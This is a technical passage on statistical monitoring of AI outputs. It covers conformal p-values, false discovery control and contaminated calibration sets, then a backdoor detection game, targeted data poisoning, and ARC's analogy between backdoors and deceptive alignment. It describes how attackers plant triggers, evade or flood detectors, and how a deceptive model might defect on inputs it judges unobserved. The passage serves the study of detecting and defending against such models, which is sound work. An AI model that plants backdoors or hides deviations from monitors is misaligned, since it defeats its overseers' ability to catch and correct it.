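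Splitting leaves less data for calibration. If the shop uses 100 of its 199 conversations to learn the score, it has 99 left. But only the calibration cases have to be trusted and exchangeable with the new one, so the shop can train the score on thousands of unvetted conversations, or use a model trained elsewhere, and keep all 199 for calibration. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states the condition that the score must be trained independently of the calibration data. Staff violate this condition if they look at the 199 scores and adjust the second model until they all seem low, because the model was not adjusted in the same way to lower the scores of new conversations.

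Leave-one-out, bootstrap and cross-conformal methods lie between the two. They waste less data because they score each trusted case with a model that did not train on it. However, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) caution in *Beyond Validity* that these methods do not automatically keep the exact guarantee.

The use of these p-values as an alarm goes back to surveillance of ships and vehicles. Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, compared each new route with its nearest neighbours among earlier routes and claimed a "well-calibrated false alarm rate". Their general procedure, the Conformal Anomaly Detector, is the full version, and *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (2015) presents the split version, which needs less computation. Software now exists for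 the basic method and its extensions, including the Python package that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*.

### The smallest p-value that n cases can give

With n trusted conversations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), which is 0.05 for 19 conversations. Even if the assistant replied to a refund request by posting the shop's bank password, the p-value would be 0.05, and a detector set to α = 0.01 would not flag the reply. The shop's 199 conversations allow a level as low as 0.005, and a level of 0.001 requires at least 999.

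Randomisation formally removes the floor. Laxhammar and Falkman already used a smoothed p-value, which weights the cases tied with the new one, including the new one itself, by a random number between 0 and 1. A new case that outscores all 199 trusted ones then gets a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.005 instead of exactly 0.005. At α = 0.001, the shop flags it with probability 1/5. The false-alarm rate is now exactly α, but the shop still misses even the most extreme deviation four times out of five, based on a random draw unrelated to the reply.

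Deng and Fu (2026) find in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that randomising can produce discoveries where the ordinary p-value allows none, but does not generally replace a larger calibration set. They also show that when several outputs fall in the same gap between trusted scores, giving the smallest random numbers to the outputs with the highest scores can push the false-alarm rate of even a single test above its stated level.

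### Valid for any score, useful only for a good one

If the score is a random number that doesn't depend on the conversation, the new case is equally likely to take any rank. The detector therefore flags ordinary replies with probability at most α, as the theorem guarantees, but it also flags deviant replies with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, it is still valid even though it misses at least 99.9% of deviant replies.

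The false-alarm bound can hold for every score and every size of model because it limits only how often ordinary cases reach the top of the ranking, not where deviant cases land. The one-inclusion graph needs a class of limited capacity, but its bound of d/(n+1) also limits misses when deviations are unrelated to the input. A conformal detector has no such bound on misses. Its miss rate depends on how well the score separates deviant outputs from ordinary ones, which the shop can't work out from ordinary outputs alone.

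AUROC, the usual summary of a score's quality, is not much help at strict levels. It is the probability that a random deviant reply outscores a random ordinary one. Suppose two scores have an AUROC of 0.9. Under the first, every deviant reply scores higher than exactly 90% of ordinary replies. Under the second, half the deviant replies score higher than all ordinary ones, and the other half score higher than 80% of them. With a large calibration set and α = 0.001, the first score catches no deviant replies and the second catches half. In simulations, Hennhöfer and Preisach found that scores with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they catch.

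The choice of score also determines which kinds of oddity are detected. *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), also by Laxhammar and Falkman, describes a vessel whose route is normal as a whole but starts with a strange detour. A score that compares whole routes misses the detour because it averages over the entire route. To catch it, they slide a window along the route, score each stretch by how isolated it is compared with its neighbours, and keep the highest score. The shop would have the same problem with a forty-message conversation in which one message gives out another customer's address.

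A score based on the distance between conversations could also flag the Welsh complaint for its language alone. The second model's score assesses the label given the message, which is closer to what the shop wants to know. However, that score is only as reliable as the second model is in Welsh.

### Ten deviants in a million

Suppose a larger service's model produces a million outputs a day, ten of them deviant. With 999 trusted cases, its operators set α = 0.001, the strictest level those cases allow. The detector then raises about 1,000 false alarms a day among the 999,990 ordinary outputs. Even if it catches all ten deviant outputs, only 10 of about 1,010 flags are correct, or 1%. A score that perfectly separated deviant from ordinary outputs would not change this, because the false alarms are ordinary outputs that happen to rank above all the trusted cases.

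For about half the flags to be right, with all ten deviants caught, α would have to be 0.00001. That takes 99,999 trusted cases.

The operators can limit the false discovery rate instead of fixing the false-alarm rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m outputs and a limit α on the false discovery rate, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

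Suppose the shop checks 20 replies against its 199 trusted conversations and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The limits for the three smallest p-values, in increasing order, are then 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. If those p-values are 0.005, 0.015 and 0.015, the next is 0.04 and the rest exceed 0.1, the procedure flags three replies. It flags the second even though its p-value is over its limit, because the third p-value is within its limit. Whether a reply is flagged therefore depends partly on the other replies in the batch.

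Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the procedure controls the false discovery rate when used with split conformal p-values. The rate is at most α times the share of ordinary outputs in the batch, provided that the ordinary outputs are independent of one another and of the trusted cases. Deng and Fu extended the result to smoothed p-values with ties.

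The floor of 1/(n+1) on p-values is more restrictive here, because it means the procedure must flag either at least m/(α(n+1)) outputs or none. With m = 1,000,000 outputs, n = 999 trusted cases and α = 10%, the minimum is 10,000 flags. If only ten outputs are deviant, the procedure will flag nothing on almost every run, which controls the false discovery rate but tells the operators nothing about which outputs are deviant.

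Hennhöfer and Preisach work out a smaller case that shows how sharp the cutoff is. With 1,000 trusted cases, a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%, the procedure either flags nothing or flags at least ten cases. If the batch contains ten anomalies and the score separates them perfectly, the procedure finds them all. If it contains five, even the best possible score finds only 3.1% of them on average, because the procedure flags them only in the rare batches where enough ordinary cases also reach the top.

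Ten deviants in a batch of a million can reach the minimum by themselves only if n+1 is at least 1,000,000/(0.1 × 10), so the operators need about a million trusted cases. This number depends only on the size of the batch, the number of deviants and the permitted share of false flags, so better scores cannot reduce it.

### Many outputs, one calibration set

Like d/(n+1), the conformal bound holds on average over random draws of the trusted cases, but the operators compare every output with the same list of them. If that list happens to contain few strange conversations, all the day's p-values are too small.

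Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of any two ordinary outputs have a correlation of 1/(n+2), provided that the scores have no ties. For 199 trusted cases that is about 0.005, but the effect adds up over many outputs. Fisher's combination test, for instance, adds the logarithms of the p-values in a batch to decide whether the batch contains any outlier, and it assumes that the p-values are independent. With three new outputs for every calibration case and a target of 5%, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% in large samples, and it approaches 50% as the batch grows. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid because it tolerates this kind of dependence, in which the p-values tend to rise and fall together.

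Even so, its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The false-alarm rate for any one set is random, and its exact distribution is known when scores have no ties. With 999 trusted cases and α = 0.001, a detector flags any output that scores above the highest trusted case. The false-alarm rate is then the share of ordinary outputs that score above that case, and the probability that it exceeds x is (1 − x) to the power 999. The rate exceeds the target for 37% of calibration sets and is more than three times the target for 5% of them. An operator with a set in that 5% gets over 3,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000 until someone replaces the trusted cases.

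More trusted cases reduce the typical deviation from the target. With 99,999 cases, the same level of 0.001 corresponds to the hundredth-highest score, which varies much less than the highest, so the deviation is about 10%.

The alternative is to raise the p-values so that they are valid for most individual calibration sets. Bates and colleagues give several such adjustments. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% chance that the p-values are valid for the set, one adjustment raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. The operators would then need about 4,600 cases instead of 999 to flag anything at α = 0.001. The guarantee is still an average over inputs, so a detector that meets its target overall may do much worse on one kind of conversation.

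### Several p-values for one output

The shop might score each reply on several things, such as refunds, privacy and invented facts, or repeat the split conformal method with several random splits. Each score or split gives its own valid p-value for the reply. If staff flag the reply whenever any of three p-values is at most α, the false-alarm rate can reach 3α.

The average of the p-values isn't a valid p-value either. Suppose the first p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. When it is below 0.10, the second is 0.10 minus the first; otherwise the two are equal. The second is then also uniform, so each is valid by itself. But their average is exactly 0.05 whenever the first is below 0.10, which happens 10% of the time. A valid p-value would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

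The average of several p-values is not always a valid p-value, but twice the average is, regardless of how many p-values there are or how they depend on each other. No smaller factor works in general. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, trace this result to earlier work and add others. Multiplying the geometric mean by e (about 2.72) also gives a valid p-value, as does the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K.

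The best rule depends on how the evidence is spread across the p-values. A reply that leaks an address but is otherwise normal would give p-values like 0.005, 0.04 and 0.30, which Bonferroni combines to 0.015, the geometric rule to about 0.11 and the doubled average to 0.23. Three random splits with one score might give 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, for which Bonferroni gives 0.06 and the doubled average 0.05. The shop has to choose the rule before looking at the results, because picking the smallest one brings back the original problem.

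P-values from repeated splits are exchangeable, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that this can improve on the rules for arbitrary dependence. The improved rule must depend on the order of the p-values, since no rule that ignores their order does better.

E-values are an alternative to p-values. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the output is ordinary. By Markov's inequality, flagging an output when its e-value reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. *E-values* (2019) gives this simplicity as the main argument for using e-values. A level of 0.001 requires an average of at least 1,000, so at least one score has to provide very strong evidence. E-values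 can also accumulate evidence over a stream of outputs.

The simplest solution is often to merge the scores before ranking. *LLmFPCA-detect* (Dubey, Guha and colleagues, 2025) looks for reviewers whose product reviews become unusual during some period, examining seven time windows for each reviewer. It ranks each reviewer's highest window score against the reference reviewers' highest scores. The p-value needs no further correction because each reference reviewer had the same seven chances to look unusual. The shop could do the same by putting its three scores on a common scale and ranking each conversation's highest. Without a common scale, the score with the largest numbers would determine every ranking.

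### When the new case no longer resembles the old ones

All these guarantees assume that an ordinary new output is exchangeable with the trusted ones. This assumption fails most often because usage changes. Suppose that after Christmas, 1% of conversations are about unwanted gifts, a topic absent from the trusted conversations, and the other 99% are as before. The bound still applies to the 99%, but the detector may flag every gift conversation. At α = 0.001, the overall false-alarm rate can then reach about 1.1%, eleven times the target.

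If the mix of inputs has changed but the assistant still treats each kind of input as before, the shop can reweight its trusted cases. Hennhöfer and Preisach review this method, which weights each case by how common its kind of input is now relative to when staff collected the examples. The p-value for a single output is then valid again if the weights are exact, and approximately valid if they are estimated. A batch requires a different method because the weighted p-values may not have the kind of dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows.

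Reweighting also raises the smallest possible p-value. Suppose the new conversation belongs to a kind that is ten times as common as before, while all 199 trusted conversations have a weight of about 1. The new conversation then has a weight of 10, and the smallest possible p-value is about 10/209, or 0.048, up from 0.005. For a kind that never occurs among the old inputs, such as the gift conversations, no finite weight exists.

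An updated model is a worse problem, because the usual replies change even when the inputs don't, and no weighting of old replies recovers the new behaviour. Suppose the assistant's maker releases a new version that offers store credit where the old one refused outright. Perhaps half of all replies would then outrank the old calibration set and be flagged. These flags correctly indicate that the behaviour has changed, but they don't help staff find the one reply that is out of character for the new version. The shop has to label a fresh set of conversations after each update. With a split detector, it may be able to keep the old scoring function, as long as it recomputes the calibration scores.

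A fraudster who can guess how the detector scores outputs may look for messages for which a wrongful refund would seem normal. This doesn't violate the false-alarm bound, which never covered deviant outputs, but it makes catch rates measured on past fraud a poor guide to future fraud. An attacker can also cause false alarms by sending hundreds of strange but harmless messages until staff stop reading the flags. This does break exchangeability, since the attacker's messages come from a different source than the trusted ones.

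### Deviant cases among the trusted examples

The trusted examples may contain deviant outputs that nobody noticed. These mostly cause misses rather than false alarms, because a deviant output with a high score sits near the top of the calibration ranking, and later outputs then need higher scores to be flagged.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 trusted outputs are deviant and all 50 score higher than every ordinary one. At α = 0.02, the detector flags a new output only if at most 19 trusted outputs score at least as high. A new deviant output must therefore outscore at least 31 of the 50. If it is of the same kind as those 50, it does so with probability 20/51, or about 39%. If the 50 were removed from the trusted set, the detector would flag such an output every time.

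*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves a general bound on the false-alarm rate when the calibration set contains some deviant cases. The rate falls below α when the deviant cases tend to score higher than the ordinary ones, as they should under any reasonable score. It can rise above α when they score lower, because they then fill the bottom of the ranking and make ordinary cases look more extreme. Even in the worst case, with 950 ordinary and 50 deviant cases, the rate is α × 1001/951, which turns 2% into 2.1%. So if the score is fixed in advance, a few deviant cases in the calibration set barely weaken the false-alarm guarantee, though they may greatly reduce the detector's ability to flag deviant outputs.

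Deleting the trusted cases with the highest scores would remove some ordinary cases along with the deviant ones. The remaining cases would then understate how high ordinary cases can score, so new ordinary cases with high scores would cause false alarms. Bashari and colleagues instead propose having people check the highest-scoring cases, 50 of them in most of their experiments, and remove only the deviant ones. Their proof that this procedure remains approximately valid requires the number of checks to be at most α(n+1).

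They tested the remedies on six image collections. The ordinary cases were everyday photographs from one standard dataset, and the outliers came from other datasets, such as handwritten digits or textures. The table shows averages over the six collections at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Catch rates are relative to those obtained by leaving the contaminated set alone.

| Treatment of the trusted cases | False alarms, 1% deviant | False alarms, 3% deviant | False alarms, 5% deviant | Relative catch rate, 5% deviant |
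|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove every deviant (needs perfect knowledge) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Delete the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest, remove the deviants | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Check 50 at random, discard the rest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Unchecked deletion catches the most only because it raises many more flags, even though the experiment supplied the true proportion of deviants. The last row shows the resolution limit again. With 50 clean cases, the p-value cannot fall below 1/51, so the detector never flags anything at the 1% level. For the same amount of human work, checking the most suspicious cases in a large, slightly contaminated set recovers most of the lost catch rate.

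Nobody tried to hide the deviant outputs in these experiments. People who check only the highest scores will never see a deviant output with a low score. An output missed this way does little harm to the ranking, but similar outputs will also pass the detector.

Laxhammar and Falkman considered adding each new case to the detector's trusted set, but warned that doing so without supervision would corrupt or bias the set. Their compromise is for a person to check only the flagged cases and to add every new case except the confirmed anomalies. This correctly keeps ordinary cases that caused false alarms, but it also adds every anomaly the detector missed, and each of these makes similar anomalies harder to catch.

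Contamination matters most when deviations are rarest. The service with ten deviants in a million outputs needed about a million trusted cases to find them at a false discovery rate of 10%. If its operators take those cases from the model's unvetted past outputs, they should expect about ten to be deviant. For ten new deviants to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold without false alarms raising it, all ten would have to outscore every old one. If old and new deviants are alike, the chance of that is about 1 in 185,000.

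## When a deviation can be caught: the backdoor detection game

A conformal detector has a bound on false alarms but not on misses, and the one-inclusion bound covers misses only when a deviation is unrelated to the input. Christiano and colleagues (ITCS 2025) prove a bound on both errors for planted deviations. In their game, an attacker alters a model so that it gives the wrong label on one input. A defender then sees a model and an input and must decide whether the model has been altered to mislabel that input.

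### The rules

Both players know the hypothesis class, and the attacker also knows the defender's method.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws one input, the trigger x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function f*, also from the class. The two functions must give opposite labels to the trigger, and they may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
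4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can use that function to label any number of random inputs, and then accepts the output or flags it.

The defender wins by accepting f or flagging f*. If the attacker has no f* that meets both conditions in step 3, the defender wins that case with either verdict. The defender's confidence is its probability of winning. A confidence of 98.5% means the false-alarm rate and the miss rate average 1.5%, so neither exceeds 3%.

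In the shop example, f is the assistant as its maker designed it, and f* is a version that a dishonest engineer has changed so that a certain message always gets a refund. The engineer has to keep ε small, or the shop would notice the wrong payments in everyday use. The shop has only one assistant, one conversation and no list of trusted examples, so it can't compare the two versions.

### Why the trigger has to be random

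If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick any two functions in the class that differ on only a few inputs and use one of those inputs as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so examining the altered one would not reveal that it had been changed.

Even a random trigger is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, there are 1,024 equally likely messages, and each function in the class labels exactly one message 1 and the rest 0. The class has VC dimension 1, so it is about as simple as a class can be. An attacker who already knows the trigger chooses the f that labels the trigger 1 and an f* that labels some other, randomly chosen message 1. The two functions differ on only two of the 1,024 messages.

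Whichever function the defender receives has one exception in a random place. The accompanying message is also random and almost certainly has the label 0. After a small adjustment for coincidences, the two situations have exactly the same probabilities, so no detector can do better than chance. The attacker succeeds by removing an existing exception instead of planting one.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn at random, so the trigger will almost certainly not be f's exception. The attacker can then change the trigger's label only by moving the exception onto it. The defender can therefore flag any message with the label 1. This fails only if the trigger is the original exception, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

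*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) restricts the attacker differently, by keeping the distribution fixed and letting the attacker choose the suspicious inputs. The defender trains the model, receives a batch of inputs from the attacker, and succeeds either by labelling most of them correctly or by noticing that the batch doesn't look like ordinary inputs. The paper proves that a defence exists whenever the VC dimension is bounded, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Neither setting is simply harder than the other, since the attacker has a choice in each that it lacks in the other.

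### The theorem

For a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence that any detector can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The 1/2 is the confidence the defender gets by guessing. Θ means that the failure probability lies between two fixed multiples of dε when d is large. Explicitly, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d−1)ε/2, wherever these bounds exceed 1/2. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is small compared with 1/d. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula because the defender can produce as many as necessary, and the theorem doesn't limit computing time.

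A smaller ε helps the defender, even though rarer deviations are usually harder to find. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because it is given the input to judge. It needs a good estimate of how f would have labelled that input, and the less f* differs from f, the more the defender can infer about f from f*.

### The detector

The detector that achieves 1 − 15dε is predict-and-compare with a vote:

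1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function under suspicion.
2. From these examples, predict the label of the input in question with the one-inclusion graph algorithm.
3. Repeat both steps r times, with fresh inputs each time.
4. Flag the output if more than half of the r predictions differ from its actual label.

Each sample contains m − 1 inputs, and this size is a compromise. Given labels from f, the one-inclusion algorithm mispredicts f on a random new input with probability at most d/m, so larger samples give better predictions. But if the function under suspicion is f*, a larger sample is more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f. The algorithm may then learn the alteration and predict the altered label, which matches the output and raises no flag. A sample is contaminated in this way with probability at most (m − 1)ε, which is at most 1/5 when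 m is just above 1/(5ε). The vote is meant to outweigh the contaminated samples.

When the defender holds f, all the labels are right, so the expected fraction of wrong votes is at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a false alarm, where more than half the votes are wrong, is at most 2d/m. Adding votes does not improve this bound, because all the votes are about the same input. If that input is hard, such as a claim very close to the assistant's threshold, all the votes may be wrong.

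A miss requires at least half the votes to be wrong about f(x*). This happens only if at least a quarter of the votes come from contaminated samples, or at least a quarter would have been wrong even with labels from f. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a quarter would be wrong with clean labels is at most 4d/m. For contamination, we can use the much stronger Hoeffding inequality because the samples are independent. If each sample is contaminated with probability at most 1/5, the contaminated share reaches 1/4 with probability at most exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200).

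The coin in step 4 of the game is fair, so the overall failure probability is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates. This average is at most 3d/m + ½exp(−r/200). Since m exceeds 1/(5ε), the term 3d/m is less than 15dε, and enough votes make the exponential term negligible.

The proof's 4d/m figure depends on the trigger x* being random. Because x* is drawn without regard to how well anyone can predict f there, the average error d/m applies to it as to any ordinary input. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the predictor does badly.

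### What it costs for d = 100

Suppose d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, so the altered assistant differs from the original on at most one conversation in 100,000. Each vote then uses 20,000 samples. Before accounting for the voting error, the confidence is at least 98.5%. Reducing the exponential term to below 0.1% takes about 1,400 votes, or about 28 million samples.

| Source of error | Bound | Value |
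|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2d/m | 1.0% |
| Misses from wrong predictions | 4d/m | 2.0% |
| Misses from contaminated samples, with 1,400 votes | exp(−r/200) | 0.09% |

The shop had only 199 trusted conversations because people had to read them. Here the labels come from querying the suspect model, so collecting 28 million samples means running the assistant on 28 million ordinary messages and having a program, rather than a person, mark the replies. Staff reading one reply per minute without a break would need 53 years. The shop could reuse the marked replies for later conversations, so it would collect them once per version of the assistant instead of once per verdict. An unlucky collection would then affect every verdict based on it, as an unlucky calibration set does for a conformal detector. The shop would also need a faster learner, since the one-inclusion algorithm takes exponential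 time.

The constants in the proof are larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose here, and the sharper Chernoff bound reduces the number of votes to about 940 and the number of samples to about 19 million.

A single prediction from one sample of m − 1 inputs, with no vote, fails with probability at most d/m + (m−1)ε/2. This bound is smallest, at about √(2dε), when m is about √(2d/ε). In the example, that means about 4,500 queries and 95.5% confidence. Voting cuts the proven bound to a third but needs about six thousand times as many queries. Voting's advantage grows as dε shrinks, because its bound is proportional to dε, while the single prediction's is proportional to √(dε). When dε is above about 0.009, the single prediction has the better proven bound.

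A confidence of 98.5% also assumes that half of all cases are triggers. If one in 100,000 cases in ordinary traffic is a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false flags for each true one. The theorem is therefore more useful for checking a particular conversation the shop already has reason to doubt than for routine screening.

### Why no detector can do much better

The proof of the upper limit constructs a case in which the defender can only guess. Suppose the shop has 99 discontinued products, each coming up in one conversation in 100,000. For each product, the assistant either allows refunds or refuses them, and the class contains every combination of these answers. All other conversations count as one common input, which can have either label whatever the answers for the products. This input and the 99 products form a shattered set of 100 points.

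The attacker chooses an f that gives the common input the label 0 and picks each of the 99 product answers by tossing a fair coin. If the trigger is a question about one of the products, the attacker reverses only that answer. This changes the assistant's output on a share of exactly ε = 0.00001 of the inputs it receives. The 99 answers still look like fair coin tosses, because reversing a fair toss leaves it just as random. Even a defender who asks about all 99 products, with unlimited time and a full description of the assistant, learns nothing about whether the trigger's answer is the original one.

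The rest of the traffic is the common input, which the defender can safely accept. The defender has to guess with probability (d−1)ε = 0.00099 and guesses wrong half the time, so its confidence is at most 99.95%. For d = 100 and this ε, the best possible detector has a confidence between 98.5% and 99.95%, and the failure probabilities at those two bounds differ by a factor of about 30.

This construction also shows how to read the theorem's miss rate. When chance draws the common input as the trigger, the attacker cannot alter its output without changing nearly all the traffic. If the coin then picks the attacker's function, the defender wins with either verdict. These default wins make up about half of the 99.95%, and nearly all of the defender's wins when the coin picks the attacker's function. When the attacker does plant an alteration, the defender can only guess. In general, if the attacker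 can plant a valid alteration on only a share q of inputs, the proof limits the miss rate among planted alterations to about 4d/(mq). In the worked example, the 2% bound allows the defender to miss every planted alteration if the attacker can plant them on no more than 2% of inputs. The bound is strong for classes in which almost any input could be the trigger, such as the functions with a single exception.

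### Where the vote came from

Christiano and colleagues adapted their detector from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on training examples. The attacker in that study sees the training examples and the one input the learner must label, and may replace up to a share η of the examples with anything. A fraudster is this kind of attacker if he can slip records into the shop's list of trusted conversations and knows what message he will send next.

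The learner divides its n examples into about 7ηn blocks, runs the one-inclusion algorithm on each, and takes a majority vote. The attacker can replace at most ηn examples, so it can corrupt at most about one block in seven. The vote is therefore wrong only if many of the uncorrupted blocks also give the wrong answer. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the error is at most 42ηd, provided that some function in the class fits the original labels. They also prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. The error is of the same order as in the detection game, with η in place of ε, even though this attacker chooses which examples to corrupt and contamination in the game is random.

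The idea is useful to the shop even without the game. Suppose one of its 199 trusted conversations may have been planted, and the class consists of thresholds. Staff could divide 198 of the conversations into three blocks of 66, make a prediction from each block, and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two blocks give wrong predictions, and the planted conversation can affect only one block. So at least one block of genuine conversations must give a wrong prediction, which has a probability of at most 3/67, or about 4.5%. Without a planted conversation, a single prediction from all 199 would be wrong with probability at most 0.5%, so protecting against one bad record raises the bound about ninefold.

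A vote over separate blocks also yields a certificate for each prediction. If 40 of 50 blocks vote for "stayed within policy" and 10 vote against, then replacing any 14 examples does not change the majority, because each replacement can change at most one block's vote. The certificate guarantees that tampering on this scale did not determine the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

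### Models with random outputs

Both results require that some function in the class fit the labels perfectly. A language model that picks its words partly at random does not meet this requirement, and the poisoning literature gives a rough idea of how much weaker the results become without it.

Suppose there are 10,000 past replies to the same message, about half of them refunds. A learner has to predict the next reply, and an attacker who knows what it will be can alter 2% of the past ones. If the learner predicts whatever the majority of past replies did, the attacker can raise its error from 50% to nearly 100%, because the number of refunds is typically within about 50 of 5,000 and the attacker can shift it by up to 200 in either direction. Hanneke and colleagues show that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness, since an attacker can force its error to about twice that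 of the best function in the class.

A learner that uses randomness can avoid this. Suppose it takes the majority of 51 replies chosen at random. About one of them will be altered, and that reply decides the majority only if the other 50 split evenly, which has a probability of about 11%. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general method. The learner picks a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes the function makes on the examples, so a little tampering changes the probabilities only a little. The learner's error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can guarantee a better order. The guarantee can be made to hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers in advance.

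The explicit upper bound is 36√(dη)·log(e/(dη)), which exceeds 100% unless dη is below about four in a million, so only the order of this result is informative at realistic sizes.

Christiano and colleagues prove their theorem only for functions with fixed labels. They suggest a definition for functions with numerical values, such as the probability of a refund, but do not give a theorem for it. If the pattern from poisoning carries over, which is a guess, the failure probability for random outputs would scale with √(dε) instead of dε. For dε = 0.001, ignoring constants, it would rise from 0.1% to about 3%, and ε would have to be a thousand times smaller to bring it back to 0.1%.

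This loss adds to the false alarms that randomness causes without any attacker, such as the 10% rate for a refund that the assistant grants one time in ten. More voting doesn't reduce that rate, because the votes identify the usual label and the reply really was unusual.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC's interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training to get the chance to behave differently later. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model and f* a deceptive one. The distribution is the training data, and the trigger is an input that tells the deceptive model it is no longer in training. ARC treats the training process itself, rather than a dishonest engineer, as the adversary, which is a worst-case assumption. The difficulty is that an unrestricted adversary always wins, while any particular restriction may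 be unrealistic.

The theorem helps only if ε is small compared with 1/d, and ARC argues that it would be. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive and cooperative models would disagree often during training, and training would remove the deception. The argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which ARC takes to be similar to d for a neural network.

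The argument is plausible but incomplete. If training removes whatever shows up in N examples, the deviations that survive have a rate of about 1/N or less, so dε is at most about d/N. The explicit bound of 1 − 15dε beats guessing only when dε is below 1/30, so the argument needs at least 30d training examples. Training also removes only behaviour that it penalises. If the people or programs that grade the answers fail to recognise a certain kind of bad answer, it can survive however often it occurs. For models with billions of parameters the bound may give no guarantee, though ARC points out that where learning works better than VC theory predicts, a detector built on learning should also do better than predicted.

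ARC itself objects that the game chooses the trigger at random, while a deceptive model would defect on inputs it had reasoned were safe for defection. Such inputs may be extremely rare in the training data or absent from it. Because d/m bounds the average error over ordinary inputs, the bound can hold even if the predictor is wrong on every input where the model would defect.

The voting doesn't help either, because it relies on relearning the model from samples of its behaviour. Almost none of those samples would be defections, but if ordinary training on well-behaved examples produced a deceptive model once, training on similar examples may produce one again. All 1,400 relearned copies might defect on the same input, agree with the suspect model, and raise no flag. Christiano and colleagues accept that their detector may be exploiting the flaw in the analogy, by using fresh samples to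 avoid a trigger that is random only under the game's rules.

The more general explanation of why the detector works has a similar problem. When ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose an f* that is unusual in some way for its class, and relearning regularizes it by replacing it with something more typical. But a main worry about deceptive alignment is that deception might be the more typical result. A model that pursues a goal and works out when to hide it may be following a more general strategy than one that has learned many separate habits of good behaviour. A method that favours general strategies would then favour the deceptive model.

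The analogy is also too pessimistic in one respect. The game lets the attacker choose f and the input distribution, but nobody designs a cooperative model or its training data to make detection hard. ARC allows these choices because it is difficult to say what one could safely assume about f or the distribution instead.

ARC proposes several other ways to restrict the attacker. The rules could require f to be learned from a dataset, limit the attacker's computation, or let the attacker choose any trigger that passes a computationally demanding test. They could also let the defender see how the attacker arrived at f*, step by step, which would correspond to watching a model during training. Jacob Hilton of ARC favoured this last approach in a talk in October 2024, suggesting that researchers look at the training data and the model as it trains to see when something like a backdoor appears.

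Later work considers an attacker who plants a backdoor by data poisoning, and so can influence the altered function only through the labels of training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that any trigger condition such an attacker installs can be reconstructed. The training procedure installs the condition by learning it from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and also resisted reconstruction.

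However, the defender in that result needs labelled examples of triggers, and the defender in the detection game has none. A shop might collect some after a series of frauds. For a deceptive model, the examples would be past defections, which the detector is supposed to catch.

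## How the guarantees weaken for high-capacity models

The worked examples so far use small hypothesis classes, with a VC dimension of 1 for thresholds, 20 for the weighted rule and 100 in the detection game. A shop that knows only that its assistant is a neural network with seven billion weights has no reason to assume a class this small. As the class grows, the one-inclusion bound rises until it no longer rules out any error rate. A conformal detector keeps its false-alarm bound at every size, but if the scoring model is flexible enough, the detector can end up flagging nothing.

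### When every labelling is possible

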